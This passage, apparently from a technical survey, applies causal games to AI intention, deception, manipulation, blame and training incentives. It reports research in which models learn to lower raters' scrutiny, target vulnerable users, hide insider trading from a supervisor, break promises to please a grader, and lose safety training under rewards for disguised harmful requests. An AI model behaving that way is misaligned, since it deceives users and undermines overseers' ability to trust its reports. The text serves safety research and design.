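These results for several decisions cover only the value of information. Everitt and colleagues' tests for the other three properties assume a single decision. Fixing the policies for later decisions can sometimes reduce several decisions to one. Fixing other agents' policies in the same way would give the value of information or control only when those agents don't know about it.

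In 2023, Hammond and colleagues described extending the four properties to several agents as a natural next step, but warned that it would be "by no means trivial". The existing tests for value of information only have to separate zero from positive values. With several agents, a test would also have to detect when the value can be negative. Otherwise, the seller could learn from it that an inspection might matter, but not whether avoiding one might be better.

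## Intention, deception, manipulation and blame

Suppose the car seller in the earlier example secretly learns that the car is worthless and sells it to a buyer who believes it is average. The seller gains 1.25 and the buyer loses the same amount, but these payoffs don't determine whether the seller deceived the buyer or deserves blame for the loss. That depends on what the seller intended, what the buyer believed and what else the seller could have done. Researchers have used causal models to define each of these.

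### Intention

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He foresaw both results. To tell which of them he intended, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask whether he would still have had a reason to start the fire if the result had been certain to happen anyway. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and the fire costs him 3:

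| What is certain to happen anyway | Bob starts the fire | Bob does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither result | 7 | 0 |
| Bob gets the insurance money | 7 | 10 |
| Alice loses her car | 7 | 0 |

If Bob were sure of the money, he would do better without the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice were going to lose her car anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

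This test builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In their definition, an agent who takes action a intends to affect the variables in a set O if, for some alternative a′,

E[payoff from a] ≤ E[payoff from a′, with the variables in O set to the values that a would give them]

and no smaller part of O is enough. The definition uses sets because people can have several reasons for an action. Suppose Louis plants a bomb that will kill two people, gains 50 from each death and spends 10 on the bomb. If one victim were going to die anyway, he would still get 90 by planting it and only 50 by staying at home. He would have no reason to plant it only if both were going to die anyway, so he intended both deaths. The condition about smaller sets keeps out side effects. Without it, we could add Alice's car to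 Bob's insurance money and conclude that he intended both.

Under this test, an agent also intends the means to its ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to find beans, run the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step, so it intends all of them. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its payoff. This is also the graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive.

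The two definitions differ on which value of a variable the agent intends. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition, the agent intends the best value it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video recommender that is rewarded when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system an even larger reward, whatever it recommended. Under the older definition, the system intends the user to fall asleep but doesn't intend the user to watch.

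Ward and colleagues avoid this by making the outcome certain only under particular values of the exogenous variables, and looking for the smallest set of such values that removes the agent's reason to act. This set excludes the evenings when the user falls asleep, because the system's choice makes no difference then. More generally, they prove that an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

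Ward and colleagues define intention more narrowly than the law does, deliberately covering only direct intent. Under their definition, someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't intend to kill the passengers. Lawyers say that such a person indirectly intends the deaths, because they are an almost certain side effect.

### Deception

Francis Rhys Ward and other researchers defined deception for structural causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement if

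1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the statement, and it is false, and
3. S does not believe the statement.

Under this behavioural definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the statement was false.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this to a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. A target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

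In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. We can check the three conditions for a weak signaller and the statement "the signaller is strong":

- If the target were never going to attack, the weak signaller would rather retreat, for a payoff of 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
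- The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen weakness. So it believes the statement, which is false.
- The signaller defends whatever its strength, so its behaviour doesn't show a belief that it is strong.

The weak signaller therefore deceives the target. The third condition holds, oddly, because the signaller's observation that it is weak makes no difference to what it does. By the same test, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either.

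The target's "belief" is also weaker than the word suggests. In equilibrium, the target knows that every signaller defends, so it learns nothing from seeing one defend and still puts the chance that the signaller is strong at 90%. It holds back because doing so has the higher expected payoff at those odds. It would also hold back at 60%, and under the definition it would still count as believing that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller in this example therefore conceals its weakness from a target that knows it might be weak.

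Sahbane and colleagues used the game to compare two ways of training an honest signaller. The first removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's during training, so the signaller can't learn to influence the target. The second, called shielding, checks each new policy against the definition of deception and rejects the deceptive ones. Both produced a signaller that defends when strong and retreats when weak. Honesty lowers the signaller's expected payoff from 2.9 to 2.8 and raises the target's from 0.9 to 1.

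In a second game, the signaller could earn something only by telling the target which of three numbers to bet on, and in 10% of cases it would earn more by misleading the target. The signaller learned nothing under the first method, because that method removed all its influence on the target, including that of honest reports. Shielding still led to honest reports. But the researchers kept the target's policy fixed and used games small enough that they could check every possible case.

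Some researchers would drop the condition about intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) requires only that a signal systematically create false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This definition is easier to test but covers more cases. For example, a shop's chatbot that raises sales by repeating a false claim from an old brochure deceives customers under this definition, even if it would repeat the claim whatever the effect on sales.

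### Manipulation and coercion

There is less agreement about manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions combine four elements in different ways: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They consider covertness the likeliest requirement, and use it to separate manipulation from its neighbours:

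| Influence | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The person knows about the influence and accepts it | A doctor explains why a patient should stop smoking |
| Coercion | The person knows about it but doesn't accept it | A gang threatens a shopkeeper |
| Manipulation | The person is unaware of it | A video service steers users into a long series, so that they keep watching because of the time they have already spent |
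| Deception, a form of manipulation | It aims at a false belief | Someone who wants a friend to miss a flight mentions recent plane crashes |

The crashes in the last example really happened, so a person can deceive without lying. The viewers of the long series need not believe anything false.

Another definition of manipulation requires the manipulator to exploit weaknesses in how a person decides. A different one doesn't require intention, only that the influence bypassed the person's reasoning and did harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. A few researchers count all intentional influence, but by that definition a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulating them.

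Each version has awkward cases. The purpose of graphic pictures on cigarette packets is quite open, but they work on emotion more than reason. Making organ donation the default raises the number of donors through inertia, and many people would call the result good. Judging harm also requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. For a recommendation system, that could be a random selection of posts, a competitor's system or no platform at all, and people's opinions would have changed over time in any of these cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes the distinction between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious.

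Covert influence is hard to represent in a causal game because, in an equilibrium, every agent responds to the policies that the others actually follow, so no agent can be unaware of another's policy. To represent it, we have to change a policy without telling the target, as with a post-policy intervention, or give the target mistaken beliefs about the game.

Coercion does not require secrecy. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition in which coercion leaves the target with only one acceptable option. In a causal game, one agent can do this to another through its choice of policy. Suppose a shopkeeper can pay a gang 3 or refuse. The gang sees this choice and then decides whether to wreck the shop, which would cost the shopkeeper 10 and the gang 1. Without a prior commitment, the gang has no reason to wreck the shop, so the shopkeeper refuses and both get 0. If the gang publicly commits to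 wrecking the shop of anyone who refuses, the shopkeeper's best response is to pay, since losing 3 is better than losing 10. The shopkeeper is still worse off than if the gang had made no commitment.

The shopkeeper pays, and the gang leaves the shop alone. Because the gang acts after the payment, a different action couldn't have prevented the shopkeeper's loss. The gang's decision rule causes the loss, because the shopkeeper pays in response to it. To see this in the model, we have to replace the rule with "never wreck the shop" and let the shopkeeper know. If we replaced it in secret, the shopkeeper would still pay.

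The gang also intended the payment, since it would have had no reason to make the threat if it had been sure of the money. But the same structure fits a state that fines people who don't pay their taxes, so the structure alone doesn't show that a threat is wrong.

### Blame for one agent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how much blame an agent deserves for a bad outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the agent's action a with an alternative a′:

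blame = [P(outcome | do(a)) − P(outcome | do(a′))] × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The first factor counts as 0 if a′ wouldn't have made the outcome less likely, and the extra cost counts as 0 if a′ costs no more than a. N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. The agent's degree of blame is the highest value over all the alternatives.

In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them but gives the sixth an 80% chance of survival. Someone who does nothing has a blame of 0 for each of the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling the lever would have cost this person 5 and N is 10, the blame for the sixth death falls to 0.4.

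Blame doesn't require intention. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully to blame for that one death by this measure, although they only meant to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame, intention and causation as separate parts of moral responsibility. We can also measure blame using probabilities other than the agent's own. If a drunk driver sincerely thought that driving was safe, for example, we can use the beliefs that the driver ought to have had.

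The choice of probabilities matters in a well-known puzzle by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was waiting nearby and would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he hadn't used the poison. If we are certain that Black would have succeeded, Jones's blame is 0, even though he killed Smith and meant to. If Black had a 90% chance of success, Jones's blame is 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and add that nobody can be certain of such a backup plan in real life. Using Jones's own beliefs seems a more convincing reply. He didn't suspect that Black was there, so by those beliefs his blame is 1. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) starts from two conditions, that the action caused the outcome and that the agent was aware of the possible moral consequences. Jones appears to meet both.

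### Blame for a group

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, consider 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish die. Each is almost sure that at least ten others will overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. No fisherman could have changed this alone, so the single-agent formula gives each a degree of blame close to 0, although together they clearly caused the disaster.

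Friedenberg and Halpern therefore define blame for groups first. They ask how much less likely the outcome would have been if the group had coordinated, and reduce the blame according to how hard coordinating would have been. If the fishermen had no common language, they might deserve little blame. It doesn't matter whether they would have wanted to coordinate, so a fisherman can't excuse himself by saying that overfishing was his best response.

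A smaller case shows how they divide the blame. Suppose three crews, A, B and C, all overfish, and the fish die if at least two crews do. Any two crews could have saved the fish by agreeing to stop. A and B could have reached an agreement at a cost of 2, but C speaks another language, so an agreement with C would have cost 6. With N = 10, the groups have these degrees of blame:

| Group | Blame |
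|---|---|
| Any crew alone | 0 |
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.8 |

We divide the total using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. We add the crews to the group one at a time, record how much each raises the group's blame, and average over all six possible orders. For A, the increases are 0 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.8 when it joins B alone, and 0.4 in each of the other three, so its share is 1/3. B's share is also 1/3 and C's is 2/15, for a total of 0.8. C overfished as much as the others but gets less blame because it was harder for C to reach an agreement.

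This is the only way to divide the blame so that the shares add up to the group's blame, the members' names don't affect their shares, and a member who adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

Blame also depends on whose beliefs we use. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a seven-member committee, five members vote against a bill that needs four votes in favour. One of the five believes that members could have put effective pressure on each other. By her beliefs, the whole committee's blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If she had thought the pressure less effective, the committee's blame would fall to 0.317 but hers would rise to 0.079, because her vote would have mattered more. If we judge each member by their own beliefs, the shares needn't add up to any common total.

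Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, use a stricter condition under which a group deserves blame only if it could have prevented the outcome, knew that it could and knew how. Crews that didn't realise how few of them could exhaust the stock would escape blame. Others object to the division of blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that the Shapley value can assign more blame to those who contributed more to a joint task. The philosopher David Cooper argued that a group's responsibility sometimes can't be divided among its members, much as no single ingredient accounts for the taste of a stew.

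### The choice of variables

In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether the person who pulled the lever intended to kill him depends on which variables the diagram uses. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him, because only the hit stops the trolley. If one variable covers both, the person intended his death.

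A second example shows that the problem goes beyond labels. Studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but gets her good grades, which are worth 10 to her and will also get her a job worth another 10, so studying gives her 19 in total. If she were sure of the grades anyway, she would also get the job, for a total of 20 without studying. If she were sure only of the job, she would get 10 without studying, so she would still study. The grades alone are enough to remove her reason to study, so by the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her. Ward and colleagues also require the smallest sufficient set, so their definition has the same problem and needs the same fix.

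What someone intends also depends on which alternatives we compare their choice with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is unemployment, but only to impress her if the alternative is an equally well-paid job that she would find dull.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that intention does depend on the model, and that the variables should reflect the distinctions the agent makes. If someone can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him, a single variable should represent both the hit and the death. This works for people because we can ask them which distinctions they make. But Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system may divide up the world in ways that match none of our variables.

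### Do AI systems have beliefs and goals?

Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test of intention for systems whose beliefs we can't inspect. We watch what the system does, arrange for some outcome to happen anyway, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the system intended the outcome. They prove that the test agrees with their original definition if the system always does the best it can after an intervention and abandons a policy whenever an alternative is just as good.

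The test works well in the video game CoinRun, where an agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was nearby.

With language models, the intervention is usually an extra sentence in the prompt, which can change more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it advised taking the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

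In another exchange, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added sentence also named the explosive, so GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions only then, or given more weight to avoiding harm. Each of these tests was a single conversation. Ward, Yang and colleagues later developed benchmarks for such intentions in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024).

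Beliefs are just as hard to determine. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily alters a language model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) offers one way around this by asking two related questions. It gives models a long chain of contacts with one link missing and asks whether a message can get through, then asks a simpler question that depends on the same link. It counts a model as deceptive if the two answers contradict each other. But the long question may just have been harder for the model, and because nobody gains from the wrong answer, we can't test whether the model intended to mislead.

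*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes the general point with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but it doesn't aim to mislead anyone. Ward's definition handles this case correctly, because making an outcome certain wouldn't change how the coins land.

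Shkolnikov applies the point to an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its boss. The researchers recorded only what GPT-4 wrote, and its replies were partly random, so a false report may not have been the reply it favoured. He suggests comparing the lie of denying a trade that happened, which protects the profit, with the lie of admitting to one that didn't, which gains nothing. A model that favours only the first lie is responding to the benefit of lying. In his own experiments on two families of open models, some apparently deceptive behaviour arose without any such response, but in other cases changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for deceiving them.

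He also objects that the prompt gave GPT-4 its role and its goal. This matters for whether models develop deceptive aims by themselves, but not for whether GPT-4 deceived its boss, because none of the definitions of intention depends on where a goal came from.

A practical measure of deception may not have to determine what a model believes. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) proposes belief misalignment, a measure that matched people's judgements of deception better than four earlier measures did. Training against it significantly reduced deception.

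### Which equilibrium?

The war game has a second equilibrium, in which the signaller always retreats and the target attacks anyone who defends. A strong signaller gets 2 by retreating and would get 1 by defending, while a weak one gets 3 by retreating. The target again attacks no one and wrongly treats the weak signaller as strong. But the weak signaller no longer deceives the target, because it would retreat even if it were certain that the target wouldn't attack.

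Blame can depend on the equilibrium in the same way. Even without a commitment, the gang's game has a Nash equilibrium in which the shopkeeper pays because of an empty threat. Compared with that equilibrium, the public commitment makes no difference, so the gang deserves no blame for it. Subgame perfection rules out that equilibrium, and the commitment then accounts for the whole loss. Subgame perfection doesn't settle the war game, because that game has no smaller part that we can solve separately.

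The definitions of intention and deception apply to particular policies, so this ambiguity disappears once we know how the agents behave. An investigator can often learn this from records or by testing the system. A designer judging a system before anyone has used it can only ask whether it would deceive people in every equilibrium or just in some.

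## AI training and human feedback modelled as games

A designer can model AI training as a game to predict what kind of policy the training will produce. The model has to include the system's decision, the people who rate or correct the system, and what each party observes and gains. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes the actions with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the system's payoff in the game diagram.

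### Learning from approval

Suppose a system writes code that a person approves or rejects. The system has time either to test the code or to polish the summary submitted with it. The code works with probability 0.8 if the system tests it and 0.6 otherwise. If the code is broken, the person finds the fault with probability 0.5 after a plain summary and 0.1 after a polished one, because a polished summary makes them check less carefully. They approve the code unless they find a fault, and the system gets a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection.

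We can build the diagram in five steps:

1. Draw the system's decision, to test or to polish.
2. Add whether the code works and how carefully the rater checks, each with an arrow from the decision.
3. Add whether the rater finds a fault, with arrows from both of these.
4. Add the rating. Its only arrow comes from whether the rater finds a fault, because that is all the rater observes.
5. Add the system's payoff, with an arrow from the rating.

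Two chains of arrows now lead from the decision to the payoff, one through the code and one through the rater's care. To separate their effects, we can work out the chance of approval if the rater always checked as carefully as after a plain summary:

| System's action | Chance that the code works | Chance of approval | Chance of approval with the rater's care held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
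| Polish | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.8 |

Polishing lowers the system's payoff by 0.1 because the code is worse, but raises it by 0.16 because the rater is less careful. Training therefore favours polishing, and the system has a control incentive over the rater's care.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found this effect in language models trained on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

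So far the rater has followed a fixed rule. If the rater can adapt, the rating becomes a decision with its own payoff. Suppose the rater gets 1 for approving working code, −2 for approving broken code and 0 for rejecting. If the system tests, code without a visible fault works 8/9 of the time, so approving it has an expected payoff of 2/3. If the system polishes, such code works only 5/8 of the time, and the expected payoff falls to −1/8. A rater who knows that the system polishes therefore rejects everything.

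The rater also rejects everything in every equilibrium, because the system would prefer to polish if there were any chance of approval. Both get 0, as in the used car market when no sale takes place. If the system could visibly commit to testing, it would get 0.9 and the rater 0.6. A fixed rating rule may be a good approximation for one short training run, but not for a period in which raters learn what the system does.

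### Which parts are agents?

We assumed that the system was an agent, but it can be hard to decide whether real software is one, because it may have several components and stages of training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm is an agent because it would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

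Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that created it. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the policy it produces, because the policy stops changing once training ends.

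They also give a procedure for finding agents by experiment, using mechanism variables:

1. Find the arrows. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair and see whether the other responds.
2. Take each arrow between two mechanisms, and cut the effects of the first mechanism's variable on everything else. If the second mechanism still responds, the first variable matters for its own sake and not only for what it leads to.
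3. Restore those effects, and cut the effects of the second mechanism's variable instead. If the response stops, the second mechanism was responding because of what its variable could bring about.
4. Call an arrow "terminal" if it passes both tests. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends a terminal arrow is a payoff. Variables joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

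Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It tries to go left or right and slips the opposite way with probability 1/4. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

while going left gets it with probability 0.3. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this over many trials, it starts going left. It also goes left if we change the ice so that it slips three-quarters of the time. Its decision rule therefore responds to both the cheese mechanism and the ice mechanism.

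If we make the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. The mouse's response to the cheese mechanism passes the second step, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. It also passes the third, because the mouse stops responding once its choice no longer affects its position. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision, the cheese as a payoff and the position as a chance variable.

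Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Every agent's decisions affect its own payoffs, and each agent's decisions and payoffs form a group separate from those of other agents.
- Agents play a best response in every situation, including those that never arise.
- Agents always break ties between equally good rules in the same way.
- Only decision rules receive terminal arrows.
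- Experimenters can make each variable any deterministic function of its parents, and agents learn of the change.

The tie-breaking assumption is strong for games. In the job market example, a similar assumption removed two of the three families of equilibria. The first assumption excludes important cases. If a person and a robot share a payoff, the procedure merges them into one agent. The procedure also misses an agent whose actions affect only other agents' payoffs, even if its policy influences how they treat it.

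The result also depends on which variables we include. If we leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the payoff.

A diagram that wrongly leaves out an agent can hide an incentive. Many learning systems combine an "actor", which chooses actions, with a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action. The actor picks the action with the highest prediction, and the critic's payoff depends only on its accuracy:

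critic's payoff = −(actual reward − predicted reward)²

Suppose one action brings a reward of 3 and another brings 5. The critic learns to predict these rewards, and the actor picks the second action. If the first action's reward rises to 7, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches. Together they pursue reward, although neither has reward itself as its payoff.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, the actor and the critic, so the single-agent test for incentives doesn't apply. They also discuss a diagram in which only the critic is an agent. In that diagram, no chain of arrows runs from the critic's prediction through the reward to the critic's payoff, so the test finds no incentive to influence the reward. If we treat the actor and the critic as one agent with one decision, the incentive appears.

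### Comparing ways to train a system

Different training methods lead to different diagrams, so *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* proposes using the diagrams to find designs with better incentives. We can do this for the system that writes code.

Instead of using direct approval, the reward can be learned from feedback. People rate a set of examples, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system trains on the predictions. The system's actions can no longer affect the ratings, which removes the causal path through the rater's care. But if the examples included polished summaries, the model will have learned that polishing gets approval 96% of the time, so the system will still polish its summaries.

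Kenton and colleagues identify this problem in the earlier proposal to reward a recommendation system for predicted clicks. The missing influence appears among the mechanisms, where how people react to summaries shapes the reward model, which shapes the system's policy. If polished summaries had made raters more careful, training would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can rely on the graphical tests for incentives only if no mechanisms other than decision rules have incoming arrows.

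A different approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. A human and a robot have the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the robot has to infer this from the human's actions.

Suppose the code-writing system is the robot. With probability 0.7 the user mainly wants reliable code, and otherwise mainly wants a clear summary. The user makes one of two requests before the system chooses. Their shared payoff is:

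| | User wants reliable code | User wants a clear summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Polish | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the system learns nothing from the request, its best choice is to test, which has an expected payoff of 0.71. If the request shows what the user wants, the expected payoff rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83. The system has a response incentive on the user's preferences, which it learns about through the request. It gains nothing from winning approval for broken code, because its payoff is what the user gets rather than a rating.

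However, the user and the system must understand the requests in the same way. In one equilibrium, the user always makes the same request and the system always tests. If they follow opposite conventions, the expected payoff is 0.57, less than if the system had ignored the request. The design also assumes that the system can't change the user's preferences. If it can, the game's graph has an arrow from the system's actions to those preferences, and the system may gain by making the user easier to please.

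A third design keeps the approval but removes the part of the reward that comes through the rater's care. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for what they call delicate variables, such as a person's political beliefs. These are hard to define a good reward for, and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. Let Z be the delicate variable and ā a default action. The system chooses the action a that maximises

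E[payoff | do(action = a), with Z as it would have been under ā]

If the default is to test, this objective gives 0.9 for testing and 0.8 for polishing, as in the last column of the first table. If the default is to polish, it gives 0.98 for testing and 0.96 for polishing, so the system tests in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With the person's position as the delicate variable, the method makes the agent take the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

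One of the method's two main limits is that a system may still change the delicate variable as a side effect. In a simulation of a recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The new objective slowed this change but didn't stop it, and had little effect on accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm, but they admit that this is hard to prove.

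Second, when actions have effects over several steps, experiments generally can't determine how much of the payoff comes through each path, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

| Design | Incentive it removes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from earlier ratings | Influencing the ratings that set the reward | The ratings don't already reflect such influence |
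| Assistance game | Winning approval for results the user doesn't want | The system can't change preferences and understands what people's actions say about them |
| Path-specific objective | Influencing the delicate variable | Side effects on that variable are harmless, and the designer can estimate the effect of each path |

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals resemble theirs or are special cases of it. One is "decoupled approval", in which people rate a different action from the one the system took, so that the action can't influence its own rating.

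### Changing feedback during and after training

Suppose we train the code-writing system on approval and then bring in raters who always check as carefully as after a plain summary. What happens depends on when we make the change:

| When the careful raters start | What the system does | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Polishes | 0.8 |
| Before training | Tests | 0.9 |

The first row is a post-policy question about how a fixed policy performs under new feedback. The second is a pre-policy question about which policy training would have produced under a different feedback rule. Only the first can be answered by testing the finished system. In repeated play, Kenton and colleagues treat a change to one round after learning has finished as an intervention on an object-level variable, and a change to every round as an intervention on a mechanism.

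Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, changed the feedback rule during training. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering harmful requests in their original form. After 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to new requests in the maths form rose from 8% to 82%, while its rate for ordinary harmful requests barely rose. The policy thus closely followed the reward rule, which depended on the form of the request.

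They also applied the rule to versions of the model first trained to follow a written set of principles, including one against helping people do harm. These versions gave harmful answers 60% of the time after 60 steps, and by 120 steps they gave them nearly as often as the original model. Continuing to reward the principles on some other prompts slowed the change further, and the rate reached 65%. After training, reminding the models of their principles didn't bring the rate of harmful answers back close to its earlier level.

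A trained model may also respond to a change in feedback that has only been described to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how models behave.

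In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had followed the leadership, the two rates would have been reversed. Its policy responded to a new belief about the grader, although nobody had rewarded it for either choice. So on this task, the trained model itself comes close to meeting Kenton's definition of an agent, which a fixed policy usually doesn't meet.

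Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also responded more strongly to the grader's preferences. When Højmark and colleagues changed which of two coding styles the grader preferred, use of the preferred style changed by 33 percentage points on average in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat. Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller increase, from 2 points to 15.

The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. A model that doesn't respond may have failed to recall the documents during the task.

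### Do trained networks optimise the payoff in the diagram?

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can consistently earn high rewards without representing reward at all. If we had modelled the coin as the CoinRun agent's payoff and assumed a best response, we would have wrongly predicted that the agent would pursue the coin after the researchers moved it.

One reply is that the payoff describes what training selects for and doesn't have to appear anywhere inside the network. Khursheed's experiment supports this for behaviour, but the reward was not a good guide to how the models reasoned. The original model and those trained on principles ended up giving harmful answers at similar rates. In the models trained on principles, though, the reasoning before 92% of harmful answers argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon, compared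 with 34% in the original model.

Another reply is to treat optimisation as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how well we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimises a given payoff. A policy that chooses at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the only optimal action scores highest. The code-writing system would score high for optimising approval if it nearly always polished, and a designer could check this before relying on the diagram.

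In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. A mouse that heads for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path may fit all three goals. They conclude that the scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system, and add that the calculations become intractable when agents influence each other.

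The first objection is less damaging if the aim is prediction, because a designer then needs only a model that fits. But several models may fit the training data equally well and make different predictions elsewhere. The second objection is too strong as a general claim, since Koller and Milch solved a game with 34 landowners, but it is serious for large systems without a convenient structure.

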